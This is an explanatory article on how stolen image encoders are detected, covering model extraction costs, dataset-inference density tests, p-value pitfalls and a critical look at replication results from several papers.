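# Proving that an image encoder was stolen: dataset inference and encoder watermarks

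## How image encoders are copied and what an ownership test must show

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get embeddings that lie close together, so a small model can work from the embeddings instead of the pixels. When such a model is trained with labels for one task, such as telling traffic signs apart, it is called a downstream classifier. One encoder can serve any number of these classifiers. A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabelled images, so its maker can train it on far more images. Some companies sell access to their encoders. The customer sends an image and gets its embedding back.

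Good encoders cost a lot to train and much less to copy. Since 2022, researchers have proposed several ways for an owner to show that another encoder is a copy of theirs. Dataset inference looks for traces of the owner's private training images in the suspect encoder's behaviour. A watermark is a secret behaviour or message that the owner places in the encoder and checks for later. How much either method proves depends on how the encoder was copied and how often the test wrongly flags an encoder that wasn't.

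### Contrastive training

Most of the encoders in this literature are trained contrastively. The usual textbook example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). SimCLR takes a batch of N unlabelled images and makes two altered views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each view into an embedding (2,048 numbers for the common ResNet-50 network), and a small extra network called the projection head maps the embedding to a shorter vector. Training adjusts both networks so that these vectors are close together for two views of the same image and far apart for views of different images. The maker then discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

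No one has to label the pictures, because the procedure keeps track of which views came from the same one. The choice of alterations matters a good deal. Two crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and Chen and colleagues suspected that a network could match them from colour alone, so they distort the colours as well. A linear classifier on top of their best encoder reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, matching a ResNet-50 trained on the labels from the start.

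The quantity that training drives down is the InfoNCE loss. It goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), and Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, still call it the standard contrastive objective. For a single view it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{c(a,\,p)/T}}{e^{c(a,\,p)/T} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{c(a,\,n_k)/T}}$$

Here $a$ is the vector for the current view, $p$ is the vector for the other view of the same image, and $n_1$ to $n_K$ are the vectors for $K$ views of other images, called negatives. The function $c$ is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The temperature $T$ is positive, and a smaller $T$ makes the loss depend more on the few negatives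 most similar to $a$. Training averages the loss over all the views in the batch.

The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the right partner in a line-up of $K+1$ candidates. A network that finds every candidate equally similar gives it $1/(K+1)$, for a loss of $\log(K+1)$. SimCLR's largest batches hold 8,192 images, so each view faces 16,382 negatives and a clueless network scores about 9.7. Line-ups of that size are part of why the training is expensive. (Some later methods avoid them. BYOL, which comes up below, has no negatives at all and trains one network to predict the output of a slowly updated twin.)

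Two features of the formula matter for ownership. It contains no class labels, and it pulls together views of each training image. As a result, the encoder may treat those images slightly differently from images it wasn't trained on, and dataset inference looks for that difference.

### Direct and extracted copies

A direct copy is made from the victim encoder's own weights. For example, an employee might steal the file and possibly fine-tune the encoder (train it a little further on new data) or prune it (delete some of the weights) before using it. To make an extracted copy, the copier sends images to the owner's paid service, collects the embeddings, and trains a new network to return the same embeddings for the same images. The new network contains none of the victim's weights and can have a different architecture.

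A direct copy contains whatever the owner hid in the weights, at least until someone tampers with it. An extracted copy inherits only what appeared in the victim encoder's outputs for the copier's queries, and a copier who doesn't know the owner's secret trigger pattern won't send images that contain it. A good result on fine-tuned direct copies is therefore not evidence that an ownership test will work on extracted ones.

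Copying an encoder takes less work than training one. Contrastive training has to learn from scratch where each image belongs relative to all the others, whereas a copier gets that position by sending a query. The answer is also very informative, with 2,048 numbers where a classifier would return a label or a handful of probabilities. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, compared copying from embeddings with copying from labels, using an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The victim scored 79.0% on the CIFAR-10 task, copies trained on its embeddings scored 75.5%, and copies trained on labels from a classifier built on it scored 66.9%. The gap widens when the copier has only unsuitable images to send. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, queried a similar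 victim with pictures of house numbers. The copy agreed with the victim on 50.7% of test images when trained on embeddings and on 19.2% when trained on labels.

*SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) estimates, at cloud prices that are now out of date, that pre-training a ResNet-50 encoder with BYOL cost $5,713.92 (72 hours on 32 V100 graphics processors). Copying it into a larger ResNet-101 cost an estimated $72.49, nearly 80 times less. Most of that, about $50, is query fees paid to the encoder's owner, for 50,000 images at an assumed dollar per thousand.

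Their claim that the copies perform similarly holds on some datasets but not on others. A ResNet-50 copy of the same encoder scored 94.6% on STL-10, whose unlabelled images were used as the queries, against the victim's 94.8%. On CIFAR-10 it scored 76.9% against 85.5%. Dziedzic and colleagues saw the same pattern with an encoder trained on ImageNet. After 250,000 queries, their copy was within two points of the victim on pictures of clothing but more than fourteen points behind on a dataset with a hundred classes.

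Larger encoders have also been copied. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) copied the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP in 53.9 hours on one processor. Training the original had taken 432 hours on 592 processors. Classifiers built on the copy were at least 93% as accurate as those built on the original. The team also copied a commercial encoder from the company Clarifai for $16. Training and testing their four classifiers through Clarifai's paid service had cost them $931.60.

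Training a leading image encoder takes enormous resources. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that one training run of Meta's 7-billion-parameter encoder takes 61,440 hours on H100 processors, and that the whole project used roughly 9 million processor-hours. The project total better reflects what a copier saves, because copying also avoids the failed experiments. Imitation needs surprisingly little data. In *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used weights that Meta had released to imitate the largest DINOv2 encoder on 1.2 million images. Across 19 benchmarks, their copy matched a smaller official version whose training had used 142 million images. In a side experiment, they imitated only the single summary vector for each image. Classification barely suffered, but accuracy at segmentation (deciding what each pixel belongs to) was 44.0, compared with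 50.0 when they also imitated the finer-grained outputs. A thief who can buy only one vector per image from a paid service would probably end up with a similar weakness.

Owners can try to prevent copying by altering the embeddings before selling them. Sha and colleagues added noise, which cut the extracted copy's accuracy from 72.9% to 41.0% but cut the accuracy of the owner's encoder from 73.4% to 9.8%. Rounding the embeddings had little effect on either. Owners are therefore left with proving theft after it happens.

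### Why the tests for classifiers do not carry over

Dataset inference was first developed for classifiers, where it relies on decision boundaries, the places where a small change to an input changes the predicted class. Training pushes a classifier's training examples away from these boundaries. An owner can therefore test whether their private training images lie further from a suspect model's boundaries than new images do, and the effect persists even in extracted copies. Encoders don't assign inputs to classes, so they have no decision boundaries from which to measure this distance.

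An ownership test could instead compare the training loss on private and fresh images, but Dziedzic and colleagues found in their extraction paper that this signal is much weaker in encoders than in classifiers. They guessed that encoders overfit less because the images are cropped and recoloured during training. A follow-up paper, *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022), models the density of the embeddings instead of comparing losses.

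Watermarks run into a related problem. The owner of a classifier can train it to give wrong answers on a secret set of images, such as always labelling a certain odd picture of a boat "horse". An unrelated model is unlikely to make the same mistakes. An encoder outputs no classes, so its owner has no wrong label to train it to give, and can't know which classes will matter later. If a thief uses the encoder to build a classifier for skin lesions, that classifier has no "horse" label with which to reveal the watermark. Cong and colleagues give the missing target class and the unknown later task as the reasons encoders need watermarks of their own. The secret must either be in the embeddings or be detectable through whatever classifier somebody builds on top of them.

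### The parties, and what they can see

An ownership dispute has an accuser, who is normally the owner of the victim encoder, and a suspect, who runs the disputed encoder. An arbitrator, also called a judge, decides between them. The accuser may be mistaken or dishonest, which is a reason for the arbitrator to run the test, or at least repeat it.

What a tester can learn about a suspect encoder depends on which of three levels of access they have. With the weights, the tester can inspect the network and run it on any image. With embedding access, the tester can send images to the encoder and read the embeddings, as a paying customer of an encoder service would. With classifier access, the tester sees only the labels or class probabilities from a downstream classifier built on the encoder, perhaps ten numbers per image instead of an embedding's 2,048.

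Published methods differ in how much access they assume the arbitrator has. The dataset-inference paper by Dziedzic and colleagues assumes an arbitrator, such as law enforcement, with the victim's training data and full access to every encoder involved. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which the judge only needs to query the suspect model, and the suspect need not know about it. Someone who has taken an encoder can also limit access by offering the public only a classifier. Any test that needs embeddings then has to wait until a court, or somebody with similar powers, forces the suspect to provide access, and the owner will usually need some evidence before that happens.

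An ownership test must show that the suspect encoder was derived from the victim's. An independent encoder, made without the victim's weights, outputs or private data, can be just as accurate and good at the same tasks, so the test must detect something that independent encoders lack. Dataset inference detects the use of private training data however it was obtained, so it would also flag an encoder made by someone who took the training images but never used the victim's encoder. Taking the images may well be a wrong, but it is a different one from stealing the encoder.

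### p-values and false accusations

Many of these tests produce a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the suspect were independent and the test's assumptions held. The tester picks a significance level beforehand, commonly 0.05, and calls the suspect a copy if the p-value falls below it. Dziedzic and colleagues use that level for dataset inference and treat anything above it as inconclusive, not as evidence that the suspect is independent.

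An ownership test's false-positive rate is the share of independent encoders it wrongly calls stolen, and its false-negative rate is the share of real copies it misses. Moving the score threshold for calling an encoder stolen trades one error for the other. Liu and colleagues describe a judge who sets this threshold by scoring several models of known origin. If the judge chooses the highest score among the independent models, hardly any copy escapes, but the next independent model might well score a little higher and be wrongly called stolen. Choosing the lowest score among known copies makes false accusations rare, but a thief then needs to weaken the evidence only slightly to avoid detection.

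A p-value of 0.05 means that a result at least this extreme would occur 5% of the time if the suspect encoder were independent, though people often misread it as a 5% chance that the suspect is innocent. Suppose an owner screens 1,000 independent encoders and 10 real copies at the 0.05 level. The test will flag about 50 of the independent encoders by chance. Even if it also catches all 10 copies, about 50 of its 60 accusations will be false. At the 0.001 level, a test that still catches every copy would make about one false accusation and 10 correct ones.

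The share of real copies among the suspects matters just as much. If half of the suspects are copies because the owner tests only models already implicated by other evidence, about 95% of those flagged at the 0.05 level are stolen. Repeated testing makes a false accusation more likely. An owner who tries 20 independent versions of a test on one innocent encoder has a 64% chance of getting at least one result below 0.05.

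All of this arithmetic assumes that the p-value is valid, but the assumptions behind it can fail. If the owner's private images differ from the fresh ones in some ordinary way, such as coming from a different camera, even an encoder that wasn't stolen will respond to the difference, and with enough images the p-value will be tiny. A tiny p-value therefore rules out luck but not other explanations. In a recent example from text encoders, *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) applied a version of a rival watermark test to embeddings with no watermark, and the test returned statistically significant signs of ownership on several datasets, including a collection of Enron emails.

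The safer course is to run the test on many encoders known to be independent and count how many it wrongly flags as stolen. If it flags none of five, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% requires testing 59 independent encoders with no false positives. At Cong and colleagues' 2022 price for one BYOL encoder, training that many would cost about $337,000, although some of them could be encoders that others have already published.

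## Dataset inference on encoders: do the owner's training images look different to the suspect?

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposed the first version of the test, for classifiers. It measures how far an image lies from the suspect's decision boundaries. A tester who sees only labels can use Blind Walk, which adds random noise to the image in one fixed direction, a step at a time, until the label changes, and records the distance. The tester does this thirty times for each image. The owner first collects these distances on the victim classifier and trains a small network to use them to tell private images from public ones. The owner then applies this network to distances from the suspect. A one-sided t-test checks whether the private images score more like training images, on average, than the public ones do.

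Averaging over many images can show whether a classifier was trained on them, even though a single image gives almost no evidence. Maini and colleagues proved this for a simple linear classifier. As the training set grows, the chance of guessing correctly whether a single image was in it falls towards one half, while the chance of judging the whole collection correctly stays the same.

Ten private images were often enough to detect a stolen copy. On CIFAR-10, they gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴ for a copy trained only on the victim's labels, against 0.675 for an independent classifier. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the p-value with ten images was still about 0.1 for copies made by querying. For most kinds of theft tested, fewer than 50 private images brought the p-value below 0.01.

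Dziedzic and colleagues looked at how an encoder's embeddings are distributed, because an encoder has no decision boundary to measure distance to and its loss values carry too little signal to use instead.

### The density test

If the victim encoder embeds its training images slightly differently from unseen ones, a copy trained on its embeddings should pick up some of that difference. To test for this, an arbitrator models the distribution of the suspect's embeddings for some of the private training images, then checks whether the embeddings of the remaining private images fit that distribution better than those of unseen images.

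The arbitrator needs the private training images, $D_P$, and a set of unseen images from the same source, $D_N$. They divide the private images into two parts, $D_{P1}$ and $D_{P2}$, run the suspect encoder $f$ on $D_{P2}$, and fit a Gaussian mixture model to the resulting embeddings. This model describes how densely the embeddings fill each region of space:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

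Here $h$ is an embedding and $\mathcal{N}$ is the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Each of the $K$ components is a cloud of points centred at $\mu_k$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ sets the cloud's width and tilt. The weight $\pi_k$ is the share of embeddings that belong to that cloud, so the weights add up to 1. Fitting the mixture means choosing the centres, shapes and weights that make the observed embeddings most probable. With enough components, a mixture can approximate any smooth density.

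A full covariance matrix records how every pair of coordinates varies together. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, that takes about 2.1 million values per component. For their ImageNet encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues therefore used 50 components and kept only the 2,048 variances on the diagonal of each matrix, ignoring correlations within each component. For the 512-number embeddings of their CIFAR-10 and SVHN encoders, they used ten components with full matrices.

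Next, the arbitrator computes the average log-likelihood of the held-back private images and of the unseen images:

$$u_P = \frac{1}{|D_{P1}|} \sum_{x \in D_{P1}} \log p(f(x)), \qquad u_N = \frac{1}{|D_N|} \sum_{x \in D_N} \log p(f(x))$$

A higher average means that the images fall where the map is dense. The null hypothesis is that $u_P \le u_N$, in other words that the private images fit no better than the unseen ones. A common form of the t-test divides the difference by its standard error,

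$$t = \frac{u_P - u_N}{\sqrt{s_P^2/n_P + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

where $s_P$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations of the individual log-likelihoods and $n_P$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of images. Only a large positive $t$ counts against the suspect, because the test is one-sided.

Splitting the private images protects innocent encoders. A flexible mixture overfits the images used to fit it, whichever encoder produced the embeddings, so if the arbitrator scored those images ($D_{P2}$), the private images would score better for every suspect. The arbitrator also fits a new mixture for each suspect and never compares the suspect's embeddings with the victim's, so an extracted copy could arrange its embeddings quite differently from the victim and still be flagged as stolen.

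### A worked example

Suppose an encoder returns a single number for each image, close to 0 for cats and close to 10 for boats. The arbitrator fits a mixture of two equally weighted components, centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A cat image with an output of 0.5 then has a log-likelihood of −1.74, and one with an output of 1.5 has −2.74. The log-likelihood falls as the output moves further from the centre of its component.

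Now suppose the encoder was trained on the private images and packs them slightly more tightly than unseen ones, with a standard deviation of 1 around their centres instead of 1.1. The average log-likelihood is −2.11 for the held-back private images and −2.22 for the unseen images. That gap (0.105 before rounding) is small compared with the variation between images, which has a standard deviation of 0.71 for the private images and 0.86 for the unseen ones. Someone guessing from one image's log-likelihood whether it was private would be right about 52% of the time.

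The t-test does much better because it averages:

| Images in each group | Expected $t$ | Corresponding p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | about 10⁻²¹ |

The encoder is the same in all three rows. With many images, even a tiny effect can produce a tiny p-value, so the p-value doesn't measure how much the suspect copied. An independent encoder could give the same figures if the unseen images came from a more varied source than the private ones.

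### Results on extracted copies

Dziedzic and colleagues tested three victim encoders. They trained two with SimCLR, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. The third was a pretrained ImageNet encoder from the developers of SimSiam, a training method that, like BYOL, uses no negatives. The team then extracted copies of each victim by querying it with images from four datasets. They trained each copy with the InfoNCE loss, treating the victim's and the copy's embeddings of the same image as the matching pair.

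The copies in the main results were made with 50,000 queries to each of the two smaller victims and up to 250,000 to the ImageNet victim. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so the copier of the ImageNet victim used all of them, both training and test. Independent encoders trained on other datasets served as the comparison. Each p-value below is an average over three trials.

| Encoder under test | CIFAR-10 victim | SVHN victim | ImageNet victim |
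|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 5.61 × 10⁻⁸² | 2.75 × 10⁻¹²⁵ | 6.23 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Copy, SVHN queries | 0.0397 | 6.35 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 3.33 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Copy, CIFAR-10 queries | 8.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Copy, STL-10 queries | 0.0104 | 1.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Copy, ImageNet queries | 0.00634 | 0.00981 | 3.14 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Independent, CIFAR-100 | 0.367 | 0.621 | 0.0753 |
| Independent, SVHN or CIFAR-10 | 0.296 | 0.482 | 0.542 |

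Every copy has a p-value below 0.05, and every independent encoder has one above it. The ImageNet column is the most relevant to a commercial encoder. The copies there have p-values between 3.14 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.33 × 10⁻⁴, while the independent encoders have 0.075 and 0.54. The 0.075 is uncomfortably close to the threshold, and *Holmes* (2025) describes independent classifiers that were flagged as stolen by the 2021 version of the test.

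The averaging makes the weaker results harder to interpret. An average of three p-values isn't a p-value, and the largest of the three dominates it. The copy of the CIFAR-10 victim averaged 0.0397, so one of its trials could have been as high as 0.119, which would have been inconclusive on its own.

For the two smaller victims, the evidence is by far the strongest when the copier's queries came from the victim's own training set. The copy of the SVHN victim has a p-value of 6.35 × 10⁻⁴¹ when made with SVHN queries, and none below 10⁻⁵ when made with any others. But a copier who sends the private images also trains the copy on them, so the test may be detecting that direct training more than anything the copy inherited through the victim's embeddings. A customer of an encoder service normally wouldn't have the owner's private images, so the copies made with other images are the better guide.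 Their p-values run from 1.23 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.0397, which is still a positive result but a much weaker one.

The choice of query images seems to affect the strength of the evidence at least as much as the quality of the copy does. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that better copies leave stronger evidence, but two of their own copies of the CIFAR-10 victim don't fit that pattern. The copy made with STL-10 queries scored 86.8% on the CIFAR-10 task, almost matching the victim's 87.4%, and had a p-value of 0.0104. The copy made with the victim's own training images scored only 84.8% but had a p-value of 8.73 × 10⁻⁷.

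A thief who offers a copied encoder to the public can also disguise its output. The team tried shuffling the order of the numbers in each embedding, inserting zeros, and applying a linear transformation such as scaling or adding a constant. These changes hardly affect the classifiers that customers build on the embeddings, so the copy remains nearly as useful to them. The team tested all three disguises on a copy of each victim, and all nine p-values stayed below 0.01.

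Shuffling was unlikely to defeat the test, because the arbitrator fits a new mixture to each suspect and the order of the coordinates doesn't affect the fit. The linear transformation had more effect, raising the p-value for the ImageNet copy nearly sixtyfold, from 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.45 × 10⁻³. All the disguised copies came from CIFAR-10 queries. The team didn't disguise the copies with the weakest evidence, such as the one whose p-value was already 0.0397, where a rise of that size would have hidden the theft.

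### Uneven results as the number of queries grows

If a copy learns the victim's behaviour from queries, more queries should produce stronger evidence. Dziedzic and colleagues report that they do, though their p-values for copies of the ImageNet victim show only a rough trend, with large exceptions. The table shows six of the query counts they used, and a dash means they give no result for that count.

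| Source of queries | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.0021 | 0.00033 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.092 | 0.073 | 0.00015 | – | – |
| STL-10 | 0.060 | 0.081 | – | 0.063 | 0.00011 | – |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.0036 | 0.00040 | 0.00053 | 0.000031 |

When a copy has learned too little from the victim for the test to detect, its p-value can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the jumps at low query counts are meaningless. The CIFAR-10 row is harder to explain. At 10,000 queries the copy's p-value is 8.5 × 10⁻²¹, lower than the victim's 6.23 × 10⁻¹⁴, but with three times as many queries the copy is no longer detectable at the 0.05 level. Neither similarity score for the 10,000-query copy is unusual. A misprint or an anomalous trial seems more likely than a real effect of that size.

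A smaller problem is that the team lists the last CIFAR-10 figure under 50,000 queries, but it matches the main result exactly, and they describe that copy elsewhere as using 60,000. They also used a higher temperature in the copying loss for some of the copies with more queries, so the number of queries may not be the only thing that changes across the right-hand side of the table.

The paper's claim that 50,000 to 100,000 queries are enough for detection holds at the upper end of that range. At 50,000 queries, the STL-10 copy has a p-value of 0.063, which is inconclusive under the test's own rule. This copy was closer to the victim by both similarity scores than the SVHN copy at 50,000 queries, which the test did flag.

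A thief who escapes detection by sending few queries usually gets a worse encoder, and missing such a poor copy would do the owner little harm. The test was inconclusive for the copy made with 10,000 SVHN queries (p = 0.079), but a classifier built on that copy scored 60.8% on CIFAR-10, against 90.3% for the victim. At 50,000 queries, the score rose to 73.3% and the p-value fell to 0.011. For the CIFAR-10 victim, copies made with SVHN queries first had a p-value below 0.05 at 40,000 queries, with a p-value of 0.0483 and a score of 61.4%.

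The appendix repeats several of the main tests but gives different p-values for encoders with the same descriptions. The copy of the SVHN victim made with CIFAR-10 queries has a p-value of 2.38 × 10⁻⁴ in the main results and 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the appendix, even though its two similarity scores are the same in both. The p-value for the SVHN victim itself falls from 2.75 × 10⁻¹²⁵ to 9.69 × 10⁻²²⁷. The p-value for the CIFAR-10 victim rises from 5.61 × 10⁻⁸² to 1.37 × 10⁻¹⁶, while those for its copies don't change.

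A different number of test images could produce gaps like these, as the worked example showed. All the verdicts at the 0.05 level stay the same, so the discrepancies don't overturn the main finding. But they make it unwise to interpret the exact exponent of a p-value, or to tell a court that one suspect is a trillion times more suspicious than another.

### A repetition by another team

Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models*, compared their own method with the density test for detecting whether an encoder had trained directly on a given dataset. This should be the easy case, since the victim, which trained directly on the owner's data, usually has the lowest p-value in the results of Dziedzic and colleagues.

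The test did badly when Xie and colleagues applied it to ten published encoders that had all trained on ImageNet, with p-values ranging from 0.15 to 0.99. One of these encoders, a ResNet-50 trained with SimSiam, had a p-value of 0.56. Dziedzic and colleagues, whose ImageNet victim was also trained with SimSiam, had reported 6.23 × 10⁻¹⁴. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 4 of the 20 encoders that had trained on the images in question and none of the 20 that hadn't.

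Many of the failures are too consistent to be noise. Five of the ten ImageNet encoders had a p-value of 0.99, which in a one-sided test means the private images fit the mixture clearly worse than the unseen ones. The CIFAR-10 results for MoCo v3, another contrastive method, show the same reversal. All four encoders trained on the private images had p-values of 0.99 or 1, while the four that weren't ranged from 0.06 to 0.82. Training apparently left a trace in these encoders, but in the opposite direction from the one the test is designed to detect.

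A plausible reason for such a reversal is that contrastive training also pushes different images apart, which could leave the training images more thinly spread than new ones. An arbitrator could switch to a two-sided test, but would then need another reason to believe that a difference in either direction comes from training.

The repetition has weaknesses too, because Xie and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and may have run it differently from Dziedzic and colleagues. They write that dataset inference requires processing the entire training set, whereas Dziedzic and colleagues used 200,000 of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images. Xie and colleagues report that one run on ImageNet took nearly three hours (10,014 seconds) on a single graphics processor.

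Their numbers also contain errors or unexplained differences. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, they give a p-value of 0.15 in one place and 1 in another. They report that the test caught 30% of the encoders trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but the detailed p-values for that experiment are identical to those for CIFAR-10. Somebody probably pasted the same table twice, so readers can't check the 30%.

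In *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models*, the same group (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) later trained encoders to fill in hidden parts of a picture, a method called masked image modelling. They used subsets of ImageNet with 50 and 100 classes, and the density test detected none of the encoders. Dziedzic and colleagues had developed that test on contrastively trained encoders, so this result limits where the test applies but doesn't contradict their experiments.

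The density test performed well in its inventors' experiments but poorly in a competing team's. An independent team could settle much of the disagreement by running the original code on the SimSiam encoder that Dziedzic and colleagues used.

### Two measures of similarity

Dziedzic and colleagues also wanted to measure how closely a copy resembled its victim. The usual approach is to build a classifier on each encoder and compare the classifiers' answers, but the result depends on which task the tester picks. They instead proposed two scores that compare embeddings directly, both using 20,000 of the private images.

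The first score relies on mutual information, which measures how much one encoder's embedding of an image reveals about the other encoder's embedding of it. For a victim $f_v$ and a suspect $f_s$, it is

$$I(f_v, f_s) = H(f_v) + H(f_s) - H(f_v, f_s)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable the embeddings are. The last term is the entropy of the two embeddings joined end to end. If the encoders have nothing in common, the joined embeddings are as unpredictable as the two separate sets added together, and $I$ is 0. If one embedding largely determines the other, the joined entropy is smaller and $I$ is larger. The team then rescales the result:

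$$S = \frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}$$

Here $I_{\min}$ is the victim's mutual information with an untrained, randomly initialised network, and $I_{\max}$ is its mutual information with itself. A score of 0 therefore means the suspect shares no more information with the victim than an untrained network does, and a score of 1 means it shares as much as the victim does with itself.

The weak point is the entropy, which can't be computed exactly from a finite set of embeddings. The team estimates it from the distance between each embedding and its nearest neighbour. For the ImageNet encoders, this means using 20,000 joined embeddings, which are very sparse in a 4,096-dimensional space.

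Independent encoders can therefore score very high. Two encoders with no connection to the SVHN victim both scored 0.90, while its real copies scored 0.94 to 0.96. Dziedzic and colleagues suspect that the approximation causes this. Another possible explanation is that competent encoders have a lot in common, since they all have to represent the contents of the same pictures.

No single threshold works for all three victims either. An innocent encoder scores 0.90 for the SVHN victim, while three real copies of the CIFAR-10 victim score only 0.73 to 0.89. An arbitrator would have to set a new threshold for each victim, using independent encoders of known origin.

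The second score is the cosine similarity between the victim's and the suspect's embeddings of the same image, averaged over the images. Extracted copies do well on it almost by construction. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$ scaled to length 1,

$$\lVert a - b \rVert = \sqrt{2\,(1 - \cos(a,b))}$$

so a copier who trains the new network to shrink the distance to the victim's embeddings is also raising the cosine. Copies of the ImageNet victim scored between 0.39 and 0.78. The independent encoders scored about 0.002, a far clearer separation than mutual information gave.

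The gap looks wider than the paper's definition would make it. According to the text, the team averaged the absolute values of the cosines. Two unrelated random vectors with 512 coordinates have an absolute cosine of about 0.035 on average, yet some independent encoders scored 0.0007 or less. The team must have averaged the signed cosines first, letting positive and negative values cancel. The signed averages in the appendix fit this explanation. Even if the independent encoders scored 0.035, they would still be far below the lowest-scoring copy, at 0.39.

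A thief can defeat the cosine score far more easily than the density test. Shuffling the output coordinates of a copy of the ImageNet victim cut its cosine score from 0.39 to 0.005, about the level of an independent encoder. Inserting zeros had the same effect. The cosine score compares outputs coordinate by coordinate, so it fails when the positions no longer match. Mutual information stayed at 0.86 after shuffling and 0.85 after inserting zeros.

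A high cosine between two sets of undisguised embeddings would still be hard to explain without copying, because nothing makes separately trained encoders use the same coordinates, but a low cosine doesn't clear a suspect. Neither score comes with a p-value, and Dziedzic and colleagues offer them as measures of copy quality that can support dataset inference, not replace it.

### What the arbitrator needs

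The density test uses far more private data than the classifier version. Maini and colleagues needed fewer than 50 private images in most cases. Dziedzic and colleagues used 100,000 ImageNet training images to fit each mixture and another 100,000 to score it. For CIFAR-10, they split the entire training set evenly between fitting and scoring.

Anybody with these images and embedding access to the suspect could do the calculation. But an owner who sent 200,000 private images to a rival's service would be giving the rival the data the test depends on, which is a good reason to leave the test to a trusted arbitrator.

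The owner's training images also have to be private. The experiments use public datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet) as stand-ins for private ones. Thousands of people have independently trained encoders on ImageNet, and a working density test should flag all of those encoders. An owner whose training images came largely from the open web would have the same problem.

The arbitrator must also choose settings such as the number of mixture components. Dziedzic and colleagues tuned these on the victim and an untrained network, without using the suspect. An arbitrator should fix them before seeing any result for the suspect, so that nobody can pick the settings that give the lowest p-value.

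The most demanding requirement is a random split. The team's protocol is to pool all the images and divide them at random into a training set for the encoder and a validation set for the test, so that the private and unseen images come from the same distribution. The arbitrator then uses every validation image and an equal number of training images.

SVHN's official training and test images differ in distribution, so the team merged the two sets, about 99,000 images in all. They trained the victim on a random 80% and kept the other 20% as unseen images.

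The owner has to set aside a random sample of images before training. Without that sample, the owner would have to retrain the encoder, and Dziedzic and colleagues present avoiding this as an advantage of dataset inference. An owner who trained on every available image can't recreate the sample by collecting new images years later, because those will have come from different cameras and places.

The ImageNet victim could not meet this requirement because it was a finished encoder, already trained on the official training set. A new split would have meant training a replacement from scratch, so the test had to rely on ImageNet's existing split into training and test images. If those two sets differ slightly, some of the evidence against the ImageNet copies may come from that difference rather than from copying. The only check is the pair of independent encoders at 0.075 and 0.54. One was trained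 on small CIFAR-100 photographs and the other on house numbers, so neither is a good substitute for a strong encoder that an honest competitor trained on similar pictures.

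## Does dataset inference accuse innocent models or miss altered copies?

An honest competitor often trains on the same kind of pictures as the owner, and a fair ownership test should not flag that competitor's model as stolen. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the 2021 classifier test wrongly flagged such a model. They also found that a thief who trains on stolen data can escape the test by giving up some accuracy. They tested only classifiers, though, and the density test for encoders differs in ways that matter for both results.

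### An innocent classifier trained on the other half

The original experiments used an innocent model that was unusually easy to clear. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used the 50,000 training images as the private set and the 10,000 test images as the public set. They trained their independent classifier on the public images, so if anything, those images should have looked like training data, which makes a false accusation less likely.

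Szyller and colleagues randomly split the 50,000 training images in half. They trained the victim on one half and an innocent classifier on the other, so the innocent classifier saw no private images. They kept the official code and the public set. The results below are averages over five runs, each with ten private images.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 p-value | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 p-value |
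|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 87% | 10⁻¹⁸ | 65% | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Innocent, trained on the other half | 87% | 10⁻⁸ | 66% | 10⁻² |
| Innocent, trained on the public images | 64% | 0.46 | 51% | 0.67 |

At the 0.05 level, the test flags the competitor's classifier as stolen on both datasets. At 0.001, it would flag the classifier only on CIFAR-10, where the gap between the classifier's scores for private and public images was 70% as large as the victim's.

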